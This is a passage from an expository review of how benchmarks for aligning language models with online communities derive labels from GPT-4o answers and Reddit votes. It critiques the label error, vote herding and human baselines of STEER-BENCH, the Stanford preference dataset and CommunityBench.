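He et al. separated training and test material more carefully. They used comments from 2019 to 2022 and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo on the open-ended answers from 85% of the requests to GPT-4o. The multiple-choice questions in the test came from the other 15%. In a second version, the test also covered different topics from the training material.

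The fine-tuned models beat models that had received 300 relevant comments in the prompt. On the political subreddits, GPT-3.5 matched 59% of GPT-4o's answers after fine-tuning and 45% with the comments. This is surprising because GPT-4o's answers were supposed to summarise such comments. Noisy comments and long prompts may have confused the models. Llama, for instance, often replied with text unrelated to the question. Fine-tuning may also have taught the models how GPT-4o tends to summarise a discussion. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and He and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4o for both training and test data may have inflated the scores.

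Fine-tuning had much less of an advantage over a prompt that gave the subreddit's name. In the first version of the political test, fine-tuned Llama scored 60.2%, and the unmodified model given the name scored 61.6%. In the second version, where the topics did not overlap, the scores were 55.5% and 54.9%. For GPT-3.5, the fine-tuned model scored almost eight points higher than the unmodified model given the name in the first version and almost two points lower in the second. On diet, fine-tuning gained between one and four points. Each political subreddit had only about 30 test questions in the first version, so differences of a few points mean little.

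He et al. measured agreement between the answers GPT-4o gave for different communities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. r/Conservative and r/AskThe_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, scored 0.59, while r/Liberal and r/Conservative scored 0.01. Anyone who knows the forums would expect this order, but GPT-4o could presumably have predicted it too, since it could see the names. Its prompt, like the later one for STEER-BENCH, also asked for questions that would set the subreddits apart.

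### What the human annotators checked

Chen and colleagues validated their labels with four volunteers who were familiar with Reddit culture but did not have to belong to the communities. For each sampled topic, the volunteers said whether they knew the domain and the two subreddits. They then matched two open-ended answers to the right subreddits and answered one multiple-choice question on behalf of one subreddit. The researchers dropped the sections that volunteers marked as unfamiliar and combined the remaining answers by a vote in which answers from volunteers who said "yes" to familiarity counted twice as much as answers from those who said "maybe".

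To report agreement, the team used kappa, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people sort 100 answers into two equally common categories. If they guessed, they would agree on about 50. If they actually agree on 91, that is 41 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 50 more, so kappa is 41/50, or 0.82. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two people.

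The four volunteers agreed with one another at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.712. If the two options were equally common, pairs of volunteers gave the same answer about 86% of the time. Their combined answers agreed with GPT-4o's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, or about 91% of the time on the same assumption. This indicates that GPT-4o usually assigned the contrasting answers to the right sides.

However, the volunteers had an easier task than the models because they chose between only two of the four options, presumably the ones GPT-4o had picked for the two sides. For example, the sample form in the paper's appendix shows only B and D for the question about bears and men. If the best answer for r/Feminism was really A, the volunteers could not have chosen it. Their agreement is therefore much better evidence for the direction of a contrast than for the exact answer given for each community.

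The figure for human performance also seems to be wrong. Chen and colleagues write in the published abstract that "human experts achieve an accuracy of 81%", while the best models reach only about 65%. The paper's account of the human study doesn't report that accuracy. The nearest figure is the kappa of 0.815, so the abstract probably reports kappa as accuracy. The actual agreement would then be about 91%, and the apparent gap between people and models would be 26 points rather than 16.

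That wider gap is no more trustworthy, because it compares the pooled judgment of up to four people on familiar subjects with models' single answers on every subject. The number of options may matter less, because a strong model seems to rarely choose either of the two extra answers. Still, people never took the models' version of the test, so the benchmark has no established human ceiling.

He and colleagues did give people all four options. Four annotators who followed political news closely worked on 20 political questions, and three with experience of online diet communities worked on ten diet questions. They had to search each subreddit for relevant posts before answering, and those who worked on the same subreddit settled their disagreements by discussion. This check is more demanding than the one for STEER-BENCH, and agreement with GPT-4o was much lower, ranging from 75% for r/Liberal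 to 55% for r/Conservative and 50% for r/EDAnonymous, a support forum for people with eating disorders. He and colleagues call the agreement strong for most subreddits, which is generous, though the samples were tiny. The 55% figure represents 11 of 20 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

In the seven subreddits that people annotated, the annotators matched GPT-4o's answers 61% of the time on average. GPT-3.5 and Llama, after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers, matched them 63% and 66% of the time, though on different samples of questions. The models therefore agreed with GPT-4o about as often as people who had read the forums. If people would do no better on STEER-BENCH, a model that scores 65% may already have reached the human level. GPT-4o may still have been right where the annotators disagreed with it, since it was given 50 comments on a topic and they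 may have found others.

### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels usually make a good model look worse than it is. Let a be the share of questions that a model answers as the community really would, and e the share of silver labels that are wrong. If the model's errors are independent of the labeller's, and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, then:

expected measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/3

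The first term covers questions on which the model and the label are both right. The second covers questions on which both give the same wrong answer, which happens in a third of the cases where both are wrong. If the model is right on 80% of questions and 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1/3 = 72.7%. The label errors therefore lower its score by more than seven points.

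The same formula can be used to estimate true accuracy from a measured score. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a measured score of 65% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 71%. The true accuracy rises to 80% if 20% of the labels are wrong, and to 92% if 30% are wrong. The 10% error rate is close to the rate at which the STEER-BENCH volunteers disagreed with GPT-4o, which was about 9%. He and colleagues' annotators disagreed with it 39% of the time, and an error rate that high would limit even a perfect model to a score of 61%. Because the two human checks imply such different error rates, a score of 65% is weak evidence of how well the model knows the communities.

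The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Without it, the model's score equals its true accuracy, minus the share of questions on which the model is right and the label is wrong, plus the share on which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose again that the model is right 80% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong. If the model repeats half of the labeller's errors and is right on the other mislabelled questions, it loses five points and gains five, so it scores 80%. If it repeats all of the errors, it gains ten points and scores 90%.

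Shared errors can therefore put models in the wrong order. A model that is right on 70% of questions but repeats all the labeller's errors scores 80%, which is higher than the 72.7% scored by a model that is right on 80% and whose errors are independent of the labeller's. For subreddits, the shared errors might be stereotypes. If GPT-4o and another model have both learned that men dislike talking about their feelings, GPT-4o might overlook the comments in r/AskMen that contradict this, and the other model would get credit for making the same mistake.

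Studies of factual questions show that such overlap is common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, which got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong.

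Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may favour models that resemble GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini, from the same company, is the most likely to benefit. It ranked first of 13 models with demonstrations from other topics, though by a tiny margin, and second when given only the subreddit's name. But Llama-3.3-70B beat it in both set-ups with same-topic demonstrations. Any advantage is therefore small, although Llama may also share some of GPT-4o's errors.

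Using another company's model to write the labels would only partly help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that, when grading texts, different kinds of judge from different companies made errors in the same places, even in more expensive versions. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and tested model against correct answers from another source. The best source for a subreddit would be its members.

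Model-written labels cost a few dollars, and researchers can repeat the procedure with new comments, a different labeller or a different prompt. He et al. used essentially one prompt and say they would like to try others. The labels also cover subjects that surveys are unlikely to include, such as how r/linux and r/windows differ over keyboard shortcuts. They are good enough to show that naming a community moves a model's answers in the right direction. But with error rates somewhere between 9% and 39%, they cannot support fine comparisons between models, let alone a precise account of what a community thinks.

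### Comparing models with a community's own words

Researchers can avoid model-written answers by training on the posts themselves. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment to Online Communities*, did this with posts from Twitter users who discussed dieting, body image and eating disorders. They collected 2.6 million tweets from late 2022 and early 2023 and grouped users who often retweeted one another. They found six communities, including one that promoted eating disorders, one that opposed them and one devoted to the ketogenic ("keto") diet, which is very low in carbohydrates. The researchers named the communities after identifying them from this behaviour; the users had not joined a named forum.

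The researchers fine-tuned a Llama-3 model for each community on up to 10,000 tweets. Each training example paired a simple request, such as "What would you tweet?", with a real tweet as the answer. The models then generated thousands of new tweets on 27 topics, and the researchers removed any that were too similar to the originals. For comparison, they also generated tweets with an unmodified Llama-3 that was shown 250 real ones from the community.

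On most measures, the fine-tuned models' tweets were closer to the real ones than the unmodified model's were. A program trained to identify a tweet's community was right on 74% of real tweets. On a related measure, it scored 0.53 for tweets from the fine-tuned models and 0.40 for those from the unmodified model. An annotator who knew the subject compared 300 pairs of generated tweets and judged the fine-tuned model's tweet more typical of the community in 248 of them (83%). One exception was the community that discussed weight-loss drugs, where fine-tuning moved the tweets further from the originals in meaning.

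Harm was harder to judge. Two annotators with expertise in eating disorders read 360 real and generated tweets. Their kappa was 0.617 on the type of harm but only 0.453 on whether a tweet was harmful. They agreed on a category of harm for just 41 tweets, so the conclusion that fine-tuned models reproduce the kinds of harm found in each community rests on little data.

All of these checks concern the communities' text, and for that purpose the method is sounder than a test against GPT-4o's answers. Chu and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models a clinical screening questionnaire for eating disorders. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. On concern about weight and shape, the model for the community that promoted eating disorders scored 45.0, the model for the keto community 33.3, and the model for the community opposed to eating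 disorders 13.3. The researchers call the keto result a "concerning indicator" that the community may be a gateway to eating disorders.

No members took the questionnaire, because Chu and colleagues understandably considered screening them impractical and potentially unethical. The models' scores therefore have nothing to be compared with. Taking the most common answer to each question also gives each community a single score, and a high one could mean that many members are at risk or that a few very active members often write about food restriction. The models' answers are a reason to look more closely at the keto community, but they do not show how many of its members need help.

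## Labels computed from votes

Votes come from Reddit's own users, so a researcher can build labels from them without using a model to interpret the comments. The labels are still silver labels, because an automatic rule turns scores into answers and nobody in the forum has confirmed the result. The choice of rule matters because a higher score alone does not show whether a comment was better liked or seen by more readers.

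### Picking the better of two comments

The best-known rule for computing labels from votes comes from Stanford NLP's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, which contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits and uses a method published in 2022. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post. Comment A counts as preferred to comment B if A was posted later but has the higher score.

Suppose one cook answers a question in r/AskCulinary at 9 a.m. and another answers it at noon. If the noon answer ends up with a score of 60 and the morning answer with 40, the pair enters the dataset with the noon answer as the preferred one. If the scores are the other way round, the researchers drop the pair, because the morning answer may have won only through its three extra hours on the page. (One list on the dataset's page gives the order backwards, but the introduction and the data fields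 make the intended rule clear.)

The rule removes the head start of early comments but not the biases that build up once a comment is ahead. Reddit shows high-scoring comments first, and readers tend to add votes to comments that already have many. A user of the site that hosts the dataset asked about this in *Is sorting method considered during data collection?* (rayhou, 2023). The team replied that the later comment must have overcome these advantages at some point, even if it benefited from them afterwards. It added that early voters have more influence than late ones, since they decide which comment gets the advantage, but maintained that the direction of the preference is valid.

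That last claim is too strong for comments posted close together. The rule sets no minimum delay, so the later comment may be only a minute newer. Two equally good answers might be posted a minute apart, and the first few voters might happen to favour one, which then moves to the top and stays there. In about half of such cases the winner will be the later answer, and the dataset will record a preference that does not exist.

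The team also argued that the remaining bias is "not much of an issue" in practice, because models predict these labels about as well as they predict labels from people who compared two answers directly. But the models may be learning something other than what readers liked. In every pair the preferred comment is also the later one, so anything typical of later comments will correlate with the label. For example, if people who take three hours to answer write longer answers, a model could do well by choosing the longer text. A researcher could check for this by testing whether a model can identify the later of two comments when the later one scored lower.

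### How large a gap in scores is enough

A difference of a few votes can easily be due to chance. Stanford NLP therefore suggests training only on pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, and found that this improved predictions even though it left less data. But the ratio is a poor guide when the scores are small. Reddit starts each comment at one point, so scores of 4 and 2 mean three net votes against one. If four people each upvoted one of two equally good comments at random, there would be a 50% chance of a three-to-one split. Scores of 200 and 100 have the same ratio but would almost never arise this way.

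In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used the difference between scores instead. They wanted to train a small model to write supportive replies for r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people in crisis. Within a thread, they paired comments from the top 2% by score with comments from the bottom 15% and required a gap of at least 15 points. The wide gap protects well against chance differences, but the rule ignores posting times, so some of the "rejected" replies may have scored low because they arrived after most readers had left. Researchers could require both a wide gap and a preferred comment that was posted later, but fewer pairs would qualify.

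The *LLUMI* results cannot show whether the votes helped. Paid participants from Prolific rated the trained model's replies well above the forum's own comments (4.4 against 2.9 for empathy), but they gave almost the same rating, 4.3, to GPT-5-nano, which was not trained on the forum's votes. Participants did not have to belong to r/SuicideWatch, so their ratings are not evidence of what its members find supportive.

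A more direct check is to ask people which of two items they prefer and compare their choices with the scores. Glenski and colleagues did this in 2018 with pairs of images from a subreddit, and concluded that net scores reliably indicated preference only when the two scores were far apart. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reanalysed their data and found that a higher score justified only about 58% confidence that a person would prefer that image, which is less information than a poll of three people would provide, even though most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. The figure may not apply to comments, and the analysis had no equivalent of the Stanford time rule, but it suggests that a large number of votes doesn't guarantee a good label.

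### What "preferred" means in these pairs

In *Predicting Helpful Responses*, Stevens (2023) says the Stanford data lets researchers infer which response "the forum community preferred". But the people who voted are only part of that community, and the dataset's filters further narrow what "community" means here.

The creators chose forums, such as r/askscience, where they expected people to value answers for being helpful and where answers had to have some objective basis. They avoided forums entirely about personal experience. They also required each comment to have a score of at least 2, so every comment in the data had more upvotes than downvotes. A typical pair therefore compares an answer that readers liked with one they liked more. This is reasonable for the intended purpose of training a model to be helpful, but it leaves out the comments a forum rejected, which would show what its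 members disapprove of.

Pairs can also share comments, so they provide less independent evidence than you would expect from their number. The creators collected up to 50 comments per post, so one very popular late comment could beat the other 49 and appear in 49 pairs. A few busy threads can therefore account for much of what a model learns about a subreddit.

Votes are also hard to use for comparing communities because they rank comments only within one thread of one forum. To learn whether r/AskBaking and r/AskCulinary have different standards, a researcher would want both forums to judge the same two answers to the same question, but votes almost never provide that. Stanford NLP warns that a model trained on one subreddit will predict votes poorly in an unrelated one, such as a forum about cars after a forum about cooking. Different norms could explain this, but so could the change of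 subject, since votes on cooking advice give a model little information about which car advice is good.

Researchers still use the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained models on four of its subreddits and scored the results with SteamSHP, a program that Stanford NLP had trained on labels from the same dataset. If voters in r/AskCulinary favor confident answers over correct ones, both the trained model and SteamSHP will have learned the same preference, and the model will still score well.

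### From scores to shares of opinion

A pair records only which comment did better. CommunityBench, which Lin and Wei published in January 2026, estimates how a community's preference divides among several comments. It contains 12,149 items from 6,919 subreddits, collected between December 2020 and September 2025. The benchmark gives some indication of how well models handle communities in general, but it averages fewer than two items per subreddit, so it gives almost no indication of how well they handle any particular one.

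Each item comes with a profile of the community, which GPT-4o wrote from the subreddit's 50 most upvoted posts and from the top 20 comments in a thread. The items belong to four tasks of equal size:

- **Preference identification:** given the profile, a post and about four comments, the model picks the comment that the community liked best.
- **Preference distribution prediction:** given the same material, the model estimates the share of the community's preference that went to each comment.
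- **Community-consistent generation:** the model writes its own reply in the community's manner, and three other language models judge it against a competitor's reply.
- **Community identification:** given a post, the comments and their shares, the model picks the community they came from.

Lin and Wei calculate the shares from each comment's net score and the post's upvote ratio, which Reddit publishes as the percentage of votes on the post itself that were upvotes. They use this ratio to infer how many upvotes and downvotes each comment received. They then smooth the result by adding imaginary votes to every comment, so that a handful of real ones cannot produce an extreme estimate.

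In symbols, a comment has U upvotes and D downvotes, its score is s = U − D, the post's upvote ratio is r, and k is the number of imaginary votes. The estimated approval rate of the comment is:

(rk + U) / (k + U + D)

A comment's share of the community's preference is its smoothed upvote count, rk + U, divided by the sum of the smoothed counts of all comments in the item.

The paper does not state how to calculate U and D from s and r. It probably assumes that every comment has the same proportion of upvotes as the post. A comment with N votes then has rN upvotes and (1 − r)N downvotes, so s = (2r − 1)N and N = s / (2r − 1). For example, if three comments have scores of 30, 10 and 2 under a post with a ratio of 0.75, each has twice as many votes as its score. With k = 10, smoothing adds 7.5 upvotes to each.

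| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Inferred votes | 60 | 20 | 4 |
| Inferred upvotes | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| Smoothed upvotes | 52.5 | 22.5 | 10.5 |
| Estimated approval rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Estimated share of preference | 61% | 26% | 12% |

The approval rate is the same for all three comments, because the method assumed it at the start. The shares contain no new information about who liked what either. A little algebra reduces them to:

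share of a comment = (s + c) / (sum of s + c over all comments), where c = k(2r − 1)

In the example c is 5, so the procedure amounts to adding 5 to each score and dividing by the new total, which gives 35/57, 15/57 and 7/57. On this reading, the "preference distribution" is a smoothed version of the ranking by score.

Lin and Wei introduced the method to distinguish comments that have the same score but very different numbers of votes, but it treats such comments alike when they are under the same post. With an upvote ratio of 0.75, for example, it gives every comment that scores 5 the same 7.5 upvotes and 2.5 downvotes.

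Oddly, a more divisive post also makes voters appear to agree more about its comments. If voters were nearly unanimous about the post, with a ratio of 0.95, the three comments would get 57%, 28% and 16%. If voters were almost evenly split, with a ratio of 0.55, the comments would get 69%, 24% and 7%. At a ratio of exactly 0.5, the inferred number of votes is infinite, and below that it is negative for any comment with a positive score.

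Comments with negative scores cause a similar problem. If the third comment had a score of −8, the inferred number of votes would be −16 and its share would be negative. Lin and Wei do not say how they handled such comments. They may have dropped them or raised their scores to zero. Dropping them would leave out what the community rejected, and raising them to zero would give a strongly disliked comment the same score as one that went unnoticed.

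### Why shares of votes are not shares of members

On the project's website, Lin and Wei describe the distribution task as predicting "the diversity of opinions (vote distribution)" in a group. On the dataset page, they call the vote distribution a "popularity distribution", which is more accurate. To draw conclusions about members from popularity, a researcher would have to know how many people voted, and for what.

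Reddit lets a user upvote as many comments as she likes. The 63 inferred upvotes in the example could come from 63 people who each upvoted one comment, in which case 71% of them chose the first. They could also come from 45 people who all upvoted the first comment, if 15 of them (a third) also upvoted the second and three also upvoted the third. The scores are the same in both cases, and neither includes members who read the thread without voting.

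Readers also see the top comment more often than the ones below it. Suppose 1,000 people read the first comment, 330 read the second and 67 read the third. If 3% of each comment's readers upvote it and nobody downvotes, the scores would be about 30, 10 and 2, even though readers liked all three equally.

The choice of comments also affects the shares. Lin and Wei pick comments with high, middling and low scores and different emotional tones, and reject any that are too similar. This makes the test varied, but an opinion gets only one place among the options no matter how many people expressed it. Suppose a thread about a new tax has one comment against it that scores 30 and six similar comments in favour that score 20 each. The thread contains 120 points of support and 30 of opposition, but an item with one comment from each side would put the opponents ahead, 30 to 20.

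Lin and Wei report that the distributions have an average entropy of 1.54, and they take this to reflect disagreement within communities. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. With four options, it ranges from 0, when one option has the entire share, to 2, when all four are equal. Part of the measured disagreement comes from the smoothing. In the example with three comments, smoothing raises the entropy from 1.05 to 1.31.

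### What the models could predict

Lin and Wei tested 17 models released between 2024 and mid-2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The table shows five of them, including the best (DeepSeek-V3) and the worst (Llama-3.1-8B) at picking the community's favourite comment. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Model | Best comment picked | Rank correlation of predicted shares | Community identified |
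|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 0.147 | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.141 | 84.3% |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 0.168 | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.8% | 0.137 | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 0.045 | 47.4% |

The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, compares the order of the predicted shares with that of the reference shares. It is 1 if every pair of comments is in the right order, 0 if half are, and −1 if none are. Grok-4 scored highest of all the models at 0.168, which means it put about 58% of pairs in the right order.

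Lin and Wei conclude that models have a limited capacity to represent community preferences. That may be true, but part of the shortfall must come from the labels. If chance and posting times decide some of the scores, even someone who knew the community perfectly could not pick the top comment every time. Nobody appears to have measured how often regular members of a subreddit can pick it, so it is hard to say whether 40% is poor.

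The same doubt applies to Lin and Wei's finding that models did worse on smaller communities. They attribute this to the models being trained on less text from those communities. But smaller communities also cast fewer votes, which makes their scores noisier, so accuracy would be lower there even for a model that had learned about all communities equally well.

It is also unclear how much of the 40% has to do with the community. Fuller descriptions of the community improved the models' predictions, and raw conversations helped more than GPT-4o's summary. But Lin and Wei report no result for a model with no description at all. Such a model might do fairly well by choosing the wittiest or most detailed comment. Kumar and colleagues' COMPO and Goyal and colleagues' VASTU both address that comparison. GPT-4o also wrote part of the profile from a thread's top comments. If those include the options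 in the test, the profile could reveal some answers by summarizing the winning comments.

Some of the lower scores are probably technical failures. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, gave the highest share to the right comment in only 10% of the distribution items, far below chance. Lin and Wei attribute this to a weakness of reasoning models in rigid classification tasks. But they also limited all replies to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and a simpler explanation is that R1 often reached the limit before it gave an answer. Yet R1 came first on another measure of the same task, the average distance between predicted and reference shares. Its rank correlation was only 0.01, which means its ranking of the comments was almost unrelated to the reference ranking, so predictions that give every comment about the same share seem to score well on that measure.

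### The leakage test

Models did far better at identifying the community than at predicting its votes. To find out why, Lin and Wei removed the vote shares from the community identification items, leaving the post, the comments and the profiles of the candidate communities. They then divided each model's accuracy without the shares by its accuracy with them. A ratio of 1 would mean the shares made no difference.

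For most models the ratio was at least 0.85. It was 0.94 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.92 for GPT-4o, so they would have identified about 77% and 78% of the communities from the text alone, and the votes added only five to seven percentage points. Gemini-2.5-Flash, with a ratio of 0.75, and GLM-4-32B, with 0.70, depended more on the votes.

A post's topic can leak the answer. One about a failed sourdough loaf probably comes from a baking forum, and a model can tell that without knowing what bakers approve of. Lin and Wei tested for this and report that most models exploit such surface clues. A score of 84% on this task therefore mainly measures how well a model recognises topics. A test of whether models know a community's norms would need candidate communities that discuss the same subjects, as r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives do.

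### Typical replies as a substitute for votes

Some communities have too few votes to learn from, or none. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need votes. It assumes that a community ignores, buries or removes replies that offend its norms, so the replies that remain should cluster around what it accepts. A new reply that resembles many of the remaining replies is then probably acceptable too.

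The method first converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For a new question, it finds the 150 most similar earlier questions and collects the replies to them. It then measures how crowded the space around a candidate reply is, using a kernel density estimate:

density of x = average of exp(−d² / 2σ²) over the collected replies

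Here d is the distance from the candidate x to a collected reply, and σ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. Suppose only three replies were collected and σ is 1. A candidate at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from them gets a density of 0.70, while one at distances of 1, 2 and 2 gets 0.29, so the method predicts that the community prefers the first.

Gerard and Volkova tested this on seven subreddits from the Stanford dataset, where they could compare the predictions with the vote labels. The table shows how often the denser of two comments had the higher score. The first column uses 1,000 random replies from the subreddit instead of replies to similar questions. The last column gives the results for SteamSHP, which was trained on the labels. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

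| Subreddit | Density among random replies | Density among replies to similar questions | Model trained on vote labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/AskHR | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |
| r/AskSocialScience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/AskBaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/AskCulinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |

Ranking replies by their density among replies to similar questions was right 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% for the trained model. That is impressive for a method that uses no vote labels. However, the near tie in r/AskHistorians is based on only 164 test pairs, and in r/AskCulinary the density method was 15 points less accurate than the trained model.

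The collected replies included both the winners and the losers of the Stanford pairs, so the method measured how typical a reply is of all replies to such questions that scored at least 2. It did not compare accepted replies with rejected ones. Typicality is close to a descriptive norm, while votes are closer to an injunctive one. The experiment shows that typicality predicts votes somewhat, and better in some forums than in others. A reply that few people would write but most readers admire would get a low density.

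The method was more accurate when one comment's score was many times the other's. The correlation between the score ratio and accuracy was 0.48 across all seven subreddits and reached 0.90 in r/AskScienceFiction, though it was statistically significant in only four of the seven. Gerard and Volkova treat the ratio as a measure of agreement among voters and argue that the pattern rules out a fixed bias in the method, but such a bias could produce the same pattern. If voters in r/AskHR like long replies and long replies lie in dense regions, accuracy would still rise with the ratio, because chance reverses fewer labels when the gap in scores is wide. The method was 68% accurate in r/AskHR with random replies, regardless of the question, which suggests that some such general trait affects the results there.

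Gerard and Volkova then used density to train models for four communities without preference labels. Three of these communities discussed eating disorders, on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, where asking members to rate sensitive replies could do harm. The fourth documented an armed conflict on the Russian network VKontakte. Three language models judged which of two replies was more relevant and more authentic. They preferred the density-trained model to an unadapted one in 72% to 81% of comparisons, and to a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the community's posts in 54% to 58%. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is small, and it is not very certain because the judges matched the majority of three human experts in only 78% of cases.

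The method can also fail badly when no candidate resembles a real reply. In one of the paper's examples, people were discussing whether compounding pharmacies can safely sell the weight-loss drug semaglutide. The method compared two generated replies and gave the higher rank to the one that explained what a keto diet is.

Gerard and Volkova write that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent", because it depends on moderators, platform design and who is active enough to be noticed. It leaves out lurkers and people who have left. They regard the method as a tool for analysis and advise against using it across a whole platform, or in communities that are small, polarised or harmful.

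If most replies to a post about skipping meals on an eating-disorder forum congratulate the writer, congratulation will have the highest density. The density would be the same whether the members approve of these replies or those who object have stopped posting.

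## Experiments on how votes and visible content come about

People who vote on a comment have usually already seen its score and its place on the page. Archived scores cannot show how much this affects their votes, because a comment with a high score may gain more upvotes due to the score or because the comment is good. Researchers can separate the two effects by casting votes at random and recording what other users do next.

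### What one arbitrary vote does

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, reported an experiment on a news site that worked much like Reddit. Over five months they followed 101,281 comments and gave a few, chosen at random, an upvote (4,049) or a downvote (1,942; both counts are from the Wikipedia article *Social influence bias*). The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and MIT News reports that its final rating was 25% higher on average. Downvoted comments attracted more downvotes, but other users offset these with extra upvotes.

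Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the site listed comments by age, so an upvote could not move a comment up the page. Readers were presumably responding to the score itself. Taylor (2013) adds in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the random votes led more people to vote, but there was little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. At least part of the effect came from similar people voting more favourably.

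Glenski and Weninger ran an experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. A second program did the same for the newest comment under a fast-rising post. Four days later the researchers recorded each score and subtracted their own vote.

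A more recent experiment took place in 2022 on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (*Good Question!*, 2026) gave new questions zero, one or two anonymous upvotes. The table compares the effects of a single vote in the three experiments.

| | Number of items | After an upvote | After a downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| News site comments | 101,281 | Average score 25% higher | No lasting change |
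| Reddit posts | 93,019 | Average score 11% higher | Average score 5% lower |
| Reddit comments | 96,486 | No clear change in the average | Average score 37% lower |
| Stack Overflow questions | 22,856 | About 0.2 more votes from others | Not tested |

The results for Reddit comments almost reverse those from the news site. Glenski and Weninger suggest that one downvote can push a comment in a long thread out of the 200 that Reddit displayed by default, so that hardly anybody sees it again. But something went wrong with this part of the experiment. The program was supposed to choose the three treatments equally often, yet the analysis covers 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 others. Chance would rarely produce differences of more than a few hundred. The paper's introduction gives a total of 128,316 comments, so perhaps a quarter of them dropped out before the final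 count, more from some treatments than from others. That could have distorted the 37% figure. The posts split almost exactly into thirds, so their results are more trustworthy.

An average change of 11% or 25% can reverse a label that records only which of two comments scored higher, but only if the scores are close. For example, if two comments would have scored 44 and 50, an early upvote that raises the lower score by 25% brings it to 55 and reverses the label. Stanford NLP's stricter rule, which requires one score to be at least twice the other, would exclude this pair. However, averages understate the effect on the most popular material. On the news site, upvoted comments were 30% more likely to end with a very high rating, and on Reddit, upvoted posts were 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

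Early votes also matter more than late ones, at least for Reddit comments. An upvote that arrived an hour after the comment had no clear effect on its final score. Voters seem not to notice these effects. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users thought other people's votes had little influence on their own.

Votes and visible comments can also change what people write. On Stack Overflow, an upvote made an unanswered question 7.9 percentage points more likely to receive an answer. Within four weeks, 18.4% of the users who got an upvote had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of those who did not get one. If a forum's members readily upvote newcomers, newcomers will therefore write more of its text, and labels based on that text will reflect this.

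In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) varied the comments under a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million US users. Opposing comments increased reactions, replies and clicks by 15% to 43%, while supportive ones had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive. Two subreddits could therefore discuss the same question differently because someone objected early in one of them, and the objection might also change some members' minds.

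### What voters have read

In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recorded the clicks and votes of 309 Reddit users who had installed a browser extension. Between August 2015 and July 2016, these users voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening the content or the comments. They were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. They changed the order of a list on only 3% of page loads, so Reddit's default order largely determined what they saw.

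The 73% figure weakens vote labels less than it would if they came mainly from posts, because it concerns posts and most vote labels come from comments. Reddit lists posts as headlines, whereas a comment's text usually appears on the page next to the voting buttons. The participants also cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts. Lin and Wei do rely partly on post votes. They use the post's upvote ratio to infer how many people voted on each comment, and that ratio may mainly reflect reactions to a headline. All the participants were volunteers, and Reddit's pages have changed since the study, so the exact percentages may not apply today.

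### Errors that more data cannot fix

More votes remove chance differences between comments only if people vote independently. If people follow the score, more threads can still help, because luck will favour different opinions in different threads. Neither helps if the distortion always favours the same kind of comment, such as jokes, long answers or the views of people who post first.

Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, worked out when herding corrects itself. In their model, each person has a private rating r between 0 and 1 and sees the average rating so far, x. The rating she gives is λx + (1 − λ)r, where λ measures how far she follows the others. As more people rate the item, the average approaches:

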